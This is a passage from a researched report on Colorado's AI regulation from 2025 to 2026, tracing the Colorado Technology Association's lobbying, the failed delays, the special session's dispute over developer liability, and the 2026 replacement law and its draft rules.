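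Lindstedt offered the amendment at about 10:30 p.m. He said that school districts, businesses and universities had asked for more time, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight because final approval required a separate vote on Wednesday, the last day of the session. House majority leader Monica Duran had limited debate to one hour.

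Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 law and SB 25-318, talked for most of that hour. She also proposed a delay to 14 April 2026, the date Rodriguez had proposed the day before, and lost. The House then approved the amended bill on a voice vote, but it still had to adopt a formal report of its decisions. Members could propose changes to that report, and each proposal took time.

Duran tried to prevent this by calling for an immediate vote, but the House refused, 30–34. Representative Yara Zokaie, Titone's ally, then moved to reverse the bill's approval and lost 18–46 (Colorado General Assembly, *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole*, 2025). A second proposal failed 12–52 at 11:52 p.m. (Colorado General Assembly, *Floor Vote*, 2025). Titone was still speaking on a third when time ran out, and SB 25-322 died.

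The House probably would have passed the delay if it had reached a final vote that night, since 46 of its 65 members voted to keep the amended bill alive. But at least 16 of those 46 had not supported Duran's attempt to cut off further amendments, and without that cutoff the majority could not reach a final vote in time.

Titone objected to giving companies another 11 months, not to SB 25-322 itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) shows that the Finance Committee had sent the bill to the full House on her motion that afternoon, before Lindstedt added the delay. She said companies had already had plenty of time to prepare, and if legislators kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law". She thought keeping the February date would make everyone work harder on a compromise before January.

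She later told Rocky Mountain Voice that industry was more interested in making the law "go away altogether" than in improving it. Saunders told the same outlet that CTA wanted a start date of 2027 at the earliest, to allow time to address its "serious concerns". These positions are closer than they sound, because although CTA was not publicly asking for repeal, a long delay would have helped anyone who wanted repeal. Legislators did replace the law before it took effect.

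No available record shows that CTA took part in the rescue attempt. The Denver Post reported that IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in SB 25-322 in the hours before the debate, but did not mention CTA. Titone said leaders in the AI sector had called legislators after Rodriguez killed his bill, but did not say which leaders. Lindstedt's date was almost exactly the one Saunders had asked for on Monday, but Polis, Weiser and Baisley had asked for it too.

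## The August 2025 delay and the 2026 law that CTA supported

After SB 25-318 died, CTA kept asking for a start date of 2027 or later. Some founders had liked the bill better than CTA did. Richard's *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law as Congress weighs ban* reports that Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder psychologist with an AI product, had testified against the 2024 law but called the bill's relief for small startups "important improvements". Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Polis supported the ban and Weiser opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy nonprofit. The ban failed that summer, leaving the problem to Colorado's legislators.

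### The August special session

Polis called legislators back on 21 August 2025, mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall, and asked them to take up the AI law too. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez thought a special session was too short to deal with the law. Simon writes in *Colorado’s AI Act* that legislators still introduced four competing bills, two of which would have repealed all or nearly all of the 2024 law.

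The bill from Rodriguez and Titone, SB25B-004, would have replaced the 2024 law with a "Sunshine Act" based on disclosure. An early draft, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* (2025), dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the deployers' impact assessments. But it covered any important decision that a system "made, informed, or influenced", a broader test than the 2024 law's "substantial factor". Deployers would have had to tell people in advance which system they were using and at what stage. They would also have had to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the system's output within 30 days of using it, even for people who got the job or the loan.

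The draft also made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when the use of a system contributed to a violation of the law. If a hiring tool led an employer to discriminate, a rejected applicant who won in court could have collected all the damages from the software company, even if the employer was mostly to blame. To avoid liability, the developer would have had to prove that the employer misused the tool, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically prohibited it.

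On Sunday 24 August, consumer advocates, some technology companies and others reached a tentative deal. Simon writes that Rodriguez had given up the list of 20 characteristics and offered a three-month delay. By Monday morning the deal was falling apart, mainly over liability. In Simon's account, Rodriguez had removed the developers' escape clause during Senate debate, and by the time he withdrew the whole liability provision, it was too late. Simon openly sides with the law's supporters, but The Colorado Sun also reports that liability was the main cause.

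Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, "but big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". His account fits poorly with the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*, in which Loren Furman said the changes would have meant "higher legal risks for all businesses". In the statement, she also said that the Chamber and CTA had worked in good faith for a compromise, but she did not say which terms CTA had been willing to accept. Inside AI Policy reported that the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for large software companies, called the bill unworkable and urged legislators not to rush.

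That afternoon Rodriguez replaced the whole bill with one that delayed the 2024 law to 30 June 2026. Titone took her name off it in protest. The bill passed on Tuesday, 48–14 in the House and 29–3 in the Senate, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats.

The new date was six months earlier than CTA wanted, but it fell after the 2026 session, which was due to end on 13 May. That gave companies another session in which to lobby, which Titone had tried to prevent. The bill's title limited it to measures effective "no later than June 30, 2026", which probably explains why the delay was not longer. None of the law's requirements had changed, which Simon saw as proof of its resilience. Simon also predicted that the new deadline would make wholesale changes practically impossible, but legislators repealed the requirements nine months later.

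Saunders welcomed the delay as a chance to work on "practical solutions". In a joint article published in Colorado Politics in September, *From pause to possibility*, CTA and the Colorado Chamber called the delay an opportunity to build on existing progress "rather than starting over". They wanted a broader conversation and warned that rushed rules would discourage investment.

### The working group

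Polis convened a new working group in October 2025, on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation. Its members represented consumers, hospitals, school districts, and companies that make or use technology, according to Government Technology. They included CTA, Furman, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. Berrick Abramson, a professional facilitator, ran the talks. Rodriguez, who had chaired the earlier task force, was not part of the new group. When it released its draft on 17 March 2026, he told The Colorado Sun that he looked forward to reading it.

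The meetings were not fully public, so it is hard to tell who conceded what. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that members focused on liability, appeals and several key definitions once the 2026 session began. Closed meetings may have made it easier to compromise, and the approaching June deadline gave both sides a reason to do so.

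Polis announced that the agreement was unanimous. ArcaMax reported that CTA said it had voted to move the framework forward based on "targeted revisions", and that nearly every other member had also voted for revisions. In her published comments, Saunders does not specify what CTA wanted to revise. Titone warned that the yes votes came with "many caveats". Still, unlike the 2024–25 task force, this group had produced a full draft. Its proposed start date, 1 January 2027, was the one CTA had sought since the previous May, according to Law and the Workplace's *Colorado takes a major step towards rewriting its AI law* (2026).

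### Saunders returns to the committee

Rodriguez and Senate president James Coleman introduced the draft, with few changes, as SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee heard it on 5 May. Saunders testified in support, exactly a year after she had testified against SB 25-318 before the same committee. Annette Quintana, who had also spoken for CTA against the 2025 bill, testified in support too.

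Nobody opposed SB 26-189, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Other supporters included the ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition, the state's hospital association and its largest teachers' union. Consumer Reports, two labor groups and the Colorado Chamber asked for amendments, although Furman said the proposal was probably as strong as it could be, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). CTA had taken a harder line than its partners in 2025 but was now more supportive than the Chamber.

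The committee approved the bill 5–0. It then passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 (Nixon Peabody, *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Its sponsors included Baisley and Lindstedt, who had each tried to delay the 2024 law in May 2025, and Titone, who had stopped Lindstedt's attempt.

### What CTA accepted in 2026

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Under the 2024 law, the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

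| | SB 25-318 (failed in 2025) | SB 26-189 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | None | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, if the system was the principal basis for decisions | None |
| Notice before a decision | Name of the system and its developer; what it evaluates, how and why | A statement that the deployer uses such technology, and how to learn more; a public posting or link is enough |
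| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons, and the data that counted against the person | The decision and the technology's role in it; types and sources of data on request |
| Appeal or human review | Appeal only over wrong data or unlawful information, if the system was the principal basis; none for competitive decisions | Human review of any adverse decision the technology materially influenced, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
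| Opportunity to cure | None; a narrow defense for violations that a company fixed within seven days | 60 days after the attorney general's notice, until 2030 |
| Liability for discrimination | Existing law | Existing law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |
| Small deployers | Exempt from many duties | No general exemption |
| Start date | Consumer notices in May 2026; most other duties in January 2027 | January 2027 |

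CTA's clearest gains in the 2026 law were the end of impact assessments and the opportunity to cure violations. The repeal of the duty of care cannot explain CTA's change of position, because SB 25-318 would have repealed it too. CTA and its partners had asked for a 90-day cure period in December 2024, and the working group's draft included one. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reports that Rodriguez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and that the 2026 bill cut it to 60 days and gave it an end date. The attorney general decides whether a cure is possible and need not offer one for knowing or repeated violations.

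The liability section settled the dispute that had broken the August deal. In a discrimination case, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

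CTA also gave something up, because SB 26-189 requires more of some employers than SB 25-318, the bill CTA opposed. Under one version of SB 25-318, the 200-person employer in the earlier example, which ranks job applicants with software, would have had no duties to its applicants until April 2030. Under SB 26-189, it must post a notice from January 2027, explain each rejection that the ranking materially influenced, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. The law does not define "commercially reasonable", so an employer that rejects thousands of people could argue that it need not review them all.

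Fraud prevention also no longer counts as a consequential decision under the new law, which addresses the bankers' complaint about card fraud. Health care providers and insurers received broad exemptions, except when they use the technology in employment decisions.

### Lawsuits and lobbyists

Federal pressure on the 2024 law grew while Colorado negotiated. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "excessive state regulation" of AI. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming that parts of it violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the Justice Department intervened on 24 April. Woodruff reported that Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order that a federal court issued on 27 April. The two accounts are compatible if the court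 put the agreement into an order. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the suspension rested on the likelihood that the legislature would soon replace the law, not on a ruling on the merits.

CTA voted in the working group a month before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot explain that vote. But the lawsuit may have helped the bill pass the legislature, because legislators who preferred the 2024 law could no longer count on it taking effect if they did nothing.

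Rodriguez said he was not happy that the new bill was less comprehensive. He blamed the Trump administration's approach to AI and industry money, joking that the money spent on the issue could have built the Capitol its own ballroom. Simon cites an Axios count of about 150 lobbyists, working for more than 100 companies and organizations, on Rodriguez's bill in the six-day special session. That count does not show what each lobbyist wanted, and money alone does not explain why the ACLU of Colorado supported the 2026 bill. With the 2024 law facing a court challenge, its defenders may have preferred a weaker law that would survive.

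EPIC criticized the new law for removing safety and testing requirements, exempting many of the industries most likely to use the technology, and not letting individuals sue under it. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, but without impact assessments they will have less evidence of how a system treats different groups.

BSA objected to the bill in *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), citing the wider range of technology covered, the disruption of existing contracts and an "unworkable liability scheme" that would hold developers responsible for other companies' decisions. The bill limits developers' liability to intended uses, which partly answers the last objection, but a developer could still share the blame for a customer's decision if the customer used the product as designed. BSA and CTA may have disagreed because BSA speaks for software makers,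 while CTA's board also includes companies that mainly use AI, which benefit when developers bear their share of the fault.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said in a proposed policy statement that the new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and that federal law may override it.

### Writing the rules

SB 26-189 left important details to the attorney general, who had to adopt rules on disclosures, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, then held a public hearing on 26 October.

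The revised draft would presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. If a recruiter read the ranking and then interviewed the top applicants, the employer would have to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial other information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but without some presumption the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

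Crenshaw also opposed a requirement to name every source of personal data, including data brokers, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the rules became final. Weiser's office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind the office later. Technology and banking groups also pressed for more time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC also testified, and joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

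CTA does not appear to have commented on the drafts, though the Consumer Technology Association, a separate group, did. The May hearing is the latest available record of Saunders speaking for CTA, so it is not certain that she still led it in December 2026.

There was no sign of final rules by early December. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* on 20 November that the law would still take effect on 1 January 2027.
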